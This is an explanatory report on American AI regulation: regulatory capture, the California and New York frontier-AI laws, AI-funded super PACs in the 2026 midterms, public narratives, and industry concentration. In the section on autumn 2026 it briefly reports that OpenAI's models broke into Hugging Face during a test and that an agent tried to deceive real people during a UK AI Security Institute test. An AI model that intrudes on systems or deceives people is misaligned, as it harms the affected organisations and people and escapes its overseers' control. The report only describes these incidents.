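Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not invite anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews that named it |
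|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by arguing that rules would help China | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Officials' respect for prestigious executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none, the opposite of the airline case. The counts show what a small group of informed outsiders thought important, and the list they saw may have prompted some of their answers. The study is also dated, as only four experts named donations as an important channel, and AI companies' backers have since become some of the largest spenders in American elections.

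*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to shape the debate, and violations or disputed readings of existing laws such as those on privacy and copyright. One of the arguments that most often accompanied them was that regulation stifles innovation.

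Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their method couldn't do so. Reporters write about scandals more than about uneventful meetings, and a company that argues against a bill in a news article may still fail to stop it. Some of their categories also go beyond capture as Wei and colleagues define it. For example, a company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking the law without having changed it. The list is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for than as a measure of capture.

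### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California offers better evidence because its legislature published each version of its bills. Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, passed in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53 a year later.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

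| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Follow the company's own published framework |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | No duty |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incidents to report | Several kinds that raise the risk of critical harm | Mostly those that cause actual harm |
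| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's largest fines would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the first such fine could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

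AI companies won changes to SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that Wiener dropped a planned regulator after "feedback from stakeholders who worried about excessive institutional overhead". Anthropic had asked for that change, among others, and after the amendments told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill.

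The companies' opposition doesn't prove that they caused the veto. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings. Some prominent academics and members of Congress also opposed it. He may have agreed with the companies, feared losing their support, or both. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* (2025) quotes Jim Steyer, who founded a children's advocacy group and wanted stronger rules, on Newsom's motives: "He needs money from the tech industry." Steyer's opinion isn't evidence of a bargain.

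The changes that legislators made to SB 53 during 2025 are more revealing. An official analysis for the California State Assembly lists them and explains that they were meant "to address opposition concerns". Legislators:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
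- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- took protection for whistleblowers away from contractors;
- let companies keep risk assessments of models they use only internally out of public view.

Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The state's Chamber of Commerce, the CCIA and TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. The analysis doesn't show which group asked for each change. Anthropic supported the bill, so the industry as a whole did not dictate the result.

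Expert advice to Newsom may also explain SB 53's general approach. After the veto, he asked a group of experts how to regulate frontier models, and their June 2025 report emphasized transparency. That made him more likely to sign a bill built around disclosure, whatever the companies wanted. But the report doesn't explain why legislators removed the audits. An earlier analysis for the California State Assembly describes the audits as a way to carry out the experts' recommendation on outside assessments. Removing them moved the bill away from the experts' advice and toward what its opponents wanted.

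SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, largely because it defines an incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have covered a critical failure of a developer's controls, or a model acting on its own, if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Under that bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours.

This comes close to meeting Carpenter's test. Industry groups opposed the bill, legislators narrowed it in response, and the state later missed an incident that its own officials would have wanted to know about. But nobody has shown which company or group asked for the change to incident reports. Legislators may also have judged that a narrower law was better than another veto. If so, the companies influenced the law through the governor, because legislators expected him to listen to the companies.

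### How New York's law lost its toughest duties

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign it. She agreed to sign only if the legislature replaced most of the text. That autumn, before she set this condition, the San Francisco Public Press had suggested that New York's bill might have withstood lobbying better than California's.

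| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Incidents to report | Several kinds that show a higher risk of critical harm | Mostly those that cause actual harm |
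| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Dedicated regulator | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The most important provision cut from New York's bill was the ban on releasing a dangerous model. It would have let the state's attorney general argue in court that a company should not have released a model, even if the company had followed its own safety plan. The signed law, like California's, mostly requires companies to keep their own promises.

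Technology groups had spent months urging Hochul to veto or narrow the bill. She was also running for reelection in 2026, and in November 2025 a group funded by AI investors named one of the bill's authors as its first target. Hochul reportedly first proposed replacing almost the entire bill with California's text. The companies that opposed the bill got much of what they wanted, which is good evidence that they had influence.

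But Hochul had other reasons to copy California. Companies can follow one set of rules more cheaply than two, and a law that matched California's was less likely to attract its own federal lawsuit. Uniformity can't fully explain the final law, which is still stricter than California's in places. The legislature evidently bargained for some of the stricter provisions, so neither the industry nor the governor simply dictated the text.

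### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

AI money entered the 2026 elections mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks.

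The super PAC Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

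Public First, which wants stronger AI safeguards, received $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the group not spend the money on elections. This condition may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic's money could pay for the nonprofit's staff and policy work, freeing other donors' money for campaigns.

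Meta has its own groups, which focus on state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million through them. The $79 million total excludes this money because it covers only congressional races. There is apparently no complete public tally of what Meta's groups spent or how their candidates did, partly because each state has its own disclosure system. State races may matter more to AI companies than many congressional races, because states are writing the AI laws.

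The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's count is slightly lower, at $21.3 million for both networks, or about two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

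Both networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Most of the Republicans either network supported in close races lost. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

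### Why backing a winner proves little

A group can make its record look good by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Suppose it backs 90 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 10 who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money has no effect, it should expect about 90 of the 100 to win and can advertise a 90% success rate.

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite but only ten of 18 competitive ones, about what a coin toss would produce. The money may still have had an effect, because some of those ten winners might have lost without it. Measuring that effect would require a comparison with similar races in which Fairshake spent nothing.

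A candidate's defeat is just as hard to interpret. Leading the Future opposed Bores, and he lost, but the network supporting him spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future did. Attack ads may be more effective than supportive ones, or voters may have preferred Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat removed a critic without giving Leading the Future an ally on regulation.

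The network may still have gained something if the race frightened other legislators. A state senator who hopes to run for Congress now knows that sponsoring an AI bill could attract $8 million in hostile ads. If she drops the bill, that won't appear in any election record. White argues that Fairshake's influence in Congress comes largely from lawmakers' fear of it, and that its defeats in 2026 have reduced that fear. AI groups have the same problem. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that the well-funded groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn money into wins. A good test will be whether legislators in the states where these groups have spent the most introduce fewer or weaker AI bills in 2027.

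### Where the companies disagree

The two networks spent much of their money offsetting each other's spending, which is unusual. An industry is most likely to get its way when its members agree and nobody else is paying attention, as when existing airlines benefited from limits on new carriers. When Anthropic supports a bill that trade groups oppose, legislators can get technical advice from more than one side and point to Anthropic as proof that a company can comply and stay in business.

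AI companies' disagreements about regulation often follow their business interests. Anthropic supports tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would slow some of its competitors. Nvidia opposes them because it makes the chips. Meta objected to SB 1047 partly because it was then publishing the parameters of its best models, and the bill would have required developers to consider what others might do with modified copies. OpenAI and Anthropic had less reason to worry about that requirement because they kept their models on their own servers.

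Companies also change their positions. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face break-in. Brockman remained a major donor to a network that wants to override state laws. The two aims are compatible if OpenAI expects a federal law to eventually replace California's, but they make it hard to know what rules the company would accept.

### Do companies ask for regulation to burden their rivals?

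In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant the kind of capture Stigler described, in which established companies use rules to keep newcomers out. The accusation is plausible in principle, because the cost of complying with a rule often doesn't depend on a company's size. If writing safety reports and answering officials' questions costs $5 million a year, that is 0.025% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year and 1% for one that takes in $500 million.

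The laws Anthropic has supported don't fit well with the theory of regulatory capture, in which AI companies back rules that keep startups out of the market. SB 53's revenue threshold largely spares startups. One economist told Wei and colleagues that the idea of a regulatory barrier to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars.

In May 2023 OpenAI's Altman proposed something closer to Stigler's example when he suggested that Congress create an agency to license the most capable models. A licensing agency can keep competitors out entirely, as the airline board did. But by 2025 he opposed requiring companies to get approval before release, even though OpenAI had grown and had more to gain from keeping others out. This suggests that he expected licensing to slow OpenAI more than protect it, or that he had changed his mind about the risks.

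The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. One expert thought companies weren't yet trying to create barriers to competition because their products weren't commercially successful. That reason no longer holds, so whenever a company proposes a new rule, it is worth asking again whether the rule would limit competition.

A former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues a milder and more convincing version of the accusation, that large companies may want the law to require what they already do so that their competitors have to spend as much. Anthropic, for example, had published a safety framework in 2023, so SB 53 added little to its costs and more to those of less careful companies.

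A law that serves the company asking for it can also benefit the public. If one company tests its models for a month and another skips the tests, the careful company loses a month of sales. It may eventually stop testing unless the law makes both companies do it. Such a law would serve the careful company's interest and might also prevent an accident. Legislators should therefore give more weight to what a proposed rule would do than to the company's motives, which are harder to discover. They should check especially whether the rule exempts small companies and whether a newcomer could meet it.

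Other businesses and professions could also use AI rules against competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers. Lawyers, for example, might ask a regulator to stop chatbots from drafting wills and argue that this protects the public from mistakes. Some chatbots make serious mistakes, but a ban would also protect lawyers' fees. The regulator would need to compare chatbots' errors with lawyers' errors, and with what happens to people who can't afford a lawyer and die without a will.

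## How much do public narratives affect AI policy?

A policy narrative is a story about what a problem is, who or what is to blame for it and how to fix it. Suppose a family's electricity bill rises by $20 a month. A candidate for governor might blame the data center outside town and promise to make it pay more. The power company might blame its old lines and ask the state to let it raise rates to replace them. These two explanations for the same increase lead to different laws. AI companies spend much of their lobbying and election money trying to get officials and voters to believe one story rather than another.

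### The main stories about AI

Most American arguments about AI policy draw on one or more of six narratives.

| Narrative | Problem | Culprit | Remedy | Who tells it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race with China | China could overtake the United States | Regulators and others who would slow companies down | Fewer rules and faster construction | President Trump, David Sacks |
| Loss of control | AI could escape human control and kill people | Companies racing each other | A slowdown, a pause or a ban | Jacob Coxon, Dario Amodei, Bernie Sanders |
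| Harm to children | Chatbots endanger young users | Companies that release unsafe products | Safety rules and lawsuits | Common Sense Media, state attorneys general |
| Jobs and bills | AI threatens jobs, and data centers raise electricity bills | Technology companies | Make data centers pay more, or stop them | Abigail Spanberger, Kathy Hochul |
| Present harms ignored | Talk of future disasters distracts from discrimination and surveillance | Companies, and officials who listen to them | Rules for AI already in use | EPIC, AI Now Institute |
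| Hoax or marketing | People exaggerate or invent the dangers | Political opponents, or companies seeking attention | Ignore the warnings | Trump, Sacks, some critics of AI hype |

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complains that AI companies presented themselves as worried about safety and "pro-regulation" in 2023, then changed their message as power shifted in Washington.

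Stories about electricity bills and children's safety have an advantage because voters can compare them with their own lives. GZERO Media credits Spanberger's 2025 victory in the race for governor of Virginia partly to her demand that data centers "pay their fair share" for electricity. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, was pushing a California ballot measure on AI and child safety a year before the midterms, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

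Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump listed fear of AI as a hoax alongside the Russia investigation and climate change, while Sacks blamed the fear on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Some critics of the AI industry also dismiss warnings about AI, but for the opposite reason. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, observes that many of them find it easier to believe that AI is a scam than that it is powerful.

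People also combine stories. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development, but by no more than America's lead over China. If that lead is six months, his argument supports a delay of at most six months. The stories don't divide neatly by party either. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes a backlash that unites a left-wing senator with Trump's former strategist.

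### Why companies do better when nobody is watching

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in 2011 that business influence depends on salience, the amount of attention the public pays to an issue. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes his summary: "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

Voters can follow only a few issues at a time. On the rest, legislators rely on companies' experts and risk few votes by agreeing with them. Once an issue is in the news every day, a legislator who sides with a company may have to defend that choice at the next election. For example, California legislators removed the independent audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025, when AI safety was still a specialist subject. That decision would have been harder to defend after AI models started breaking into other organizations' computers.

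Culpepper gave an example from banking in an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* In 2010 a Senate committee published emails in which Goldman Sachs staff described an investment they were selling as a "shitty deal". Within days, Senate Republicans stopped blocking a financial reform bill they still disliked, because they didn't want to defend Goldman on television. In 2018, when fewer people were paying attention, Congress loosened the law for some banks.

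Companies keep some advantages even when the public is paying attention. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, notes that governments still depend on companies for investment, and that a united business community can win even a very public fight. For example, Swiss business associations helped defeat an inheritance tax by persuading voters that it would put small family firms out of business. Companies are weaker when they disagree, because a government can play them off against one another.

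If this account is right, AI companies will lose influence when the public is paying attention, especially on questions that divide the companies, and will regain some of it later.

### Why a scandal isn't enough

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why laws often pass suddenly after years of failure. Kingdon argued that three things have to coincide: officials must take a problem seriously, somebody must have a workable proposal, and the politics must be favorable. He called such a moment a policy window. It usually doesn't last long, so the people who use it, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, tend to have prepared their proposals in advance.

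Alastair Mactaggart, a California property developer, was already working on a state ballot measure on privacy when news broke in 2018 that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had taken the data of nearly 90 million Facebook users. Facing likely defeat at the polls, technology companies negotiated a privacy law with state legislators instead. Congress questioned Facebook's chief executive about the scandal but passed no law in response. Culpepper tells both stories in an interview with Gultasli, *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'*.

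Applied to AI, Kingdon's theory predicts that an alarming event will change the law only where somebody has a bill ready and the votes to pass it, and will lead to hearings and speeches elsewhere. Autumn 2026 offers a test of both theories because public attention to AI rose very quickly.

### From a break-in to calls for a slowdown

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies then signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that an agent (an AI system that acts on its own) had tried to deceive real people during one of the institute's tests (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*). These events got news coverage but did not cause a national panic.

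On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake, and that he thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

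Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Nobody can check his estimate, which is a personal judgment, but his admission about the plan is harder to dismiss because he is in a position to know.

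Politicians responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must pace the development of frontier models. Within nine hours Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed it, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

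The agreement had limits. Altman said pacing doesn't mean stopping, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic made one specific commitment, to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with office badges and company laptops. Sacks dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

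Trump called the warnings exaggerated on 13 September (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026) and a "hoax" the next day. About two weeks later, he signed the voluntary September 2026 accord with six companies. New York's city council held its AI hearing on 5 October, and the midterms were on 3 November.

### Why this warning spread and earlier ones didn't

Senior researchers had been issuing similar warnings since 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares their reach. Jan Leike's post on resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril" and got about one million views in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. (A view is one display of a post, so this doesn't mean that 100 million people read it.)

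Neither prominence nor novelty explains the difference, since Coxon was less prominent than Leike and his argument was not new. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more willing to listen. Polls showed opinion turning against data centers in February and March 2026, and by September many people distrusted the industry. The summer's break-ins had also given them a real example of AI models escaping control, which Leike's readers didn't have.

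Luck may also have played a part, through what economists call an information cascade. People often choose a full restaurant over an empty one because they assume the other diners know something. This makes the restaurant look even more popular to the next passers-by, although most of the diners were only copying each other. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

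Some critics suspected that the warnings were meant to advertise how powerful the companies' models were. Coxon told Axios that he had quit two months before his shares would have vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). This is a good answer for Coxon, but the executives who agreed with him still lead companies that could gain from the publicity.

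Coxon's post identified a problem and a culprit but no remedy, and Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, objected that he had not told people what to do. Others quickly offered remedies. Amodei proposed outside evaluators and international coordination. Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal, and OpenAI had just called for national safety requirements. As Kingdon would have expected, the proposals that got attention came mostly from people who had prepared them before the public was interested.

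### Did the attention change any binding rules?

California and New York enacted the main American laws on frontier AI developers before the surge in public alarm, so legislatures didn't need a national panic to regulate AI. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December.

But both laws lost their toughest provisions before they passed, while most voters weren't paying attention. That fits Culpepper's theory, which predicts that business will shape laws the public isn't following, not that it will block them. To show that public attention matters, one would need an example of a stronger law that passed because of it.

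No such law on frontier models had appeared by early December 2026.

| After 8 September 2026 | Does it bind frontier developers? |
|---|---|
| Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors | No, neither appears to make them hire one |
| Six companies signed the accord with Trump | No, it is voluntary |
| New York City's council debated ten AI bills | Not yet, as it had apparently not voted |
| Bloomington's council banned superintelligence | No, the mayor vetoed the ban |
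| California published recommendations for stronger rules | No, the legislature would have to act |
| Rep. Lori Trahan proposed letting states exceed the FRONTIER Act's standards | No, it is a change to a pending bill |

The California legislature passed the auditor laws before the surge, since its deadline for voting on bills was 31 August, a week before Coxon resigned.

The attention did change what politicians were willing to discuss and promise. The clearest case is Trump, who in about two weeks went from calling the danger a hoax to signing an agreement about it. But he moved only partway, because the agreement leaves companies to police themselves. Trahan's change to her bill would matter more if it became law, and the election probably influenced the change. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms,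 but Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act and has an obvious reason to interpret the results that way.

Three months is a short time to pass a law. Most state legislatures don't meet in the autumn, and members of the House were begging their speaker to delay the campaign recess so they could act on AI. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht expected the best opportunity for legislation to last from right after the midterms until the next primaries begin. The 2027 state sessions will therefore be a much better test of whether attention leads to laws.

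On 3 November, voters in several Ohio communities passed binding bans on large data centers. But most people had turned against data centers by March, so Coxon can't have started that opposition. The bans also govern buildings, not how companies train or test AI models.

### What voters told pollsters

AI was unpopular throughout 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites a finding that 26% of voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative. Polls disagree much more about whether AI affected people's votes.

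| Poll | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Published by 10 September | Is it "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate"? | 64% said it isn't |
| Pew Research Center | Published by 31 October | How important is each of 16 issues? | AI came 11th |
| NBC exit poll | Midterm voters, 3 November | How much did AI and data centers matter to your vote? | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |
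| Cygnal | After the election, discussed on 10 November | What drove your vote? | 1% chose AI, the lowest of any option |

The Pew, NBC and Cygnal questions are paraphrased here. Differences in their format explain much of the gap between 56% and 1%. Cygnal, a Republican firm, had people choose among issues, whereas NBC asked about AI and data centers directly. A voter who was angry about her electricity bill and blamed a data center could truthfully choose the cost of living in Cygnal's poll and still call data centers a major factor in NBC's. NBC also combined AI with data centers, so its figure includes people who object to a data center near their home but don't mind chatbots.

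*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports the NBC figure, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports the Cygnal figure. Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Many people evidently want AI regulation but don't choose candidates because of it. A legislator may be able to ignore them without losing votes unless an opponent makes AI an issue.

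Opposition to data centers also depends on how close they would be to voters. Xinhua's *国际观察丨美国中期选举* (2026) cites polls in which over 40% of voters opposed new data centers in the US but over 70% opposed them nearby. A town's data center ban is therefore weak evidence that its residents want less AI.

### Did AI decide the midterms?

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI didn't seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) adds that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and the feeling that government serves the wealthy. Chow gives AI a larger role, arguing that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories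 at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

Hashim's view fits the evidence better. Democrats won in states as different as Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, which suggests a national swing with broader causes than AI. The effect of any one issue is also hard to isolate. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, became more skeptical of data centers before the election and lost, while Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, made a similar shift and won.

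Politicians may still behave as if AI decided the election. Abbott and Shapiro changed their positions before anyone had voted, presumably because they feared how voters would react. According to Mills, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, read the shifts that way but acknowledged he hadn't seen either governor's private polling. If legislators believe they can lose their seats over AI, companies have less influence over them, even if that belief is wrong.

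### Can a story change people's minds?

Polls can't show whether a story changed anyone's opinion, because people who already distrust AI companies may be the most likely to read bad news about them. Researchers can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which they randomly assign people to read different stories.

Culpepper and Taeku Lee ran experiments of this kind in six countries for their book *Billionaire Backlash*, as part of surveys with nearly 70,000 respondents. Some people read a published news story about a real corporate scandal and others didn't. Lee told Grossmann that those who read one were more supportive of regulating companies, and that this was quite consistent across industries and countries. He had expected stories about individual victims to work best, but for the most part they did no better than a plain account of what the company had done. If the same holds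 for AI, advocates may not need stories about individual victims to build support for regulation.

These scandals involved banks, technology firms and other companies, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier AI. In three experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effects of AI narratives on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. This is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, although such talk could still distract legislators, who have limited time.

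People who worry about AI don't necessarily want a law. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers, found that support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether people thought existing EU rules were adequate. People who feared that AI might become uncontrollable were also more concerned about insufficient regulation. The study was not an experiment, so it can't show that the fear caused the concern.

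A story may convince Americans that a problem exists without convincing them to support the proposed solution. In another experiment, Culpepper and his colleagues had people in several countries read that the economy was rigged in favor of the rich. Support for redistribution rose in every country except the United States, where readers accepted that the system was rigged but didn't trust the government to fix it. An AI safety campaign could have the same problem if it convinces voters that AI is dangerous but not that a federal regulator would make it safer.

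Stories also stop uniting people once a subject becomes partisan. Culpepper told Gultasli that Americans of both parties held similar views on climate change in the early 1990s but were deeply divided by 2015, so Democrats and Republicans now react differently to the same oil-company scandal. Trump's talk of a hoax could divide Americans over AI in the same way, but it apparently hadn't by November, when the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in votes against data centers.

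### Do the stories only follow events and interests?

A skeptic could argue that narratives have little effect of their own. AI models did break into other organizations' computers and electricity bills did rise, and politicians then chose whatever story suited the causes they already had. Leicht makes this argument about Sanders, who had spent decades attacking large corporations and would probably have turned against AI companies anyway. The reception of earlier warnings also supports the skeptic. Leike had said much the same as Coxon, so the message alone can't explain the response to Coxon.

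Coxon's post probably also affected when the executives spoke and how many people listened. The Hugging Face break-in became public in July, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for a slower pace that month. The executives didn't jointly endorse a slower pace until September, four days after the post, though they may have been discussing it privately for weeks.

The same event can also lead people to support different remedies. The break-ins led Sanders to seek a ban, Amodei to propose outside evaluators and Trump to accept voluntary audits. Narratives seem to matter most after an event has convinced people that something is wrong and before they have agreed on what to do about it.

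Leicht has a more practical objection to seeking public attention. He argues that once many voters care about an issue, policy depends on the general political mood and becomes less precise. If unemployment rises for reasons unrelated to AI, voters may blame AI anyway and demand rules that don't fit the problem. He therefore wants experts and companies to negotiate frontier safety rules out of public view while they still can.

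His argument works best for technical rules. The public can't easily judge how a law should define a safety incident, and a badly chosen definition can make a reporting rule useless. But SB 53's definition of an incident came out of fairly quiet negotiations, and it didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. Leicht answers that advocates of AI safety are now well funded and have good access in Washington, so they can bargain with companies as near equals. That is more plausible in Congress than in a state legislature or a small city, where few safety groups have staff.

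Public attention has so far been more effective at blocking proposals than at designing them. Leicht notes that the people who defeated the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws ranged from Nashville artists to listeners of Bannon's podcast. They didn't have to agree on what the states should do instead. Opponents of a data center likewise only have to agree that they don't want it built. Supporters of a law on frontier models have to keep a similar coalition together while its members argue about audits, fines and who enforces them. Companies also have lobbyists who keep working on those details after most voters have stopped following the news.

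## Does industry concentration make frontier AI harder or easier to regulate?

A few very large companies train the most capable AI models. Some people think these companies are too powerful for any government to control, while others point out that governments can monitor a few companies much more easily than thousands.

### How concentrated is the industry?

The number of important companies varies along the chain from chips to finished models. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the seven largest known training runs were by OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. The largest, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations, roughly nine times the threshold in the California and New York laws. But about half of the notable models in the data, including many of the newest, have no estimate of training computation, so Anthropic may be missing from the top seven only because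 of missing estimates.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in units of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
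| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

All five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to uses such as recommending videos and running smaller models. The leaders' share will probably grow. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% between them and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

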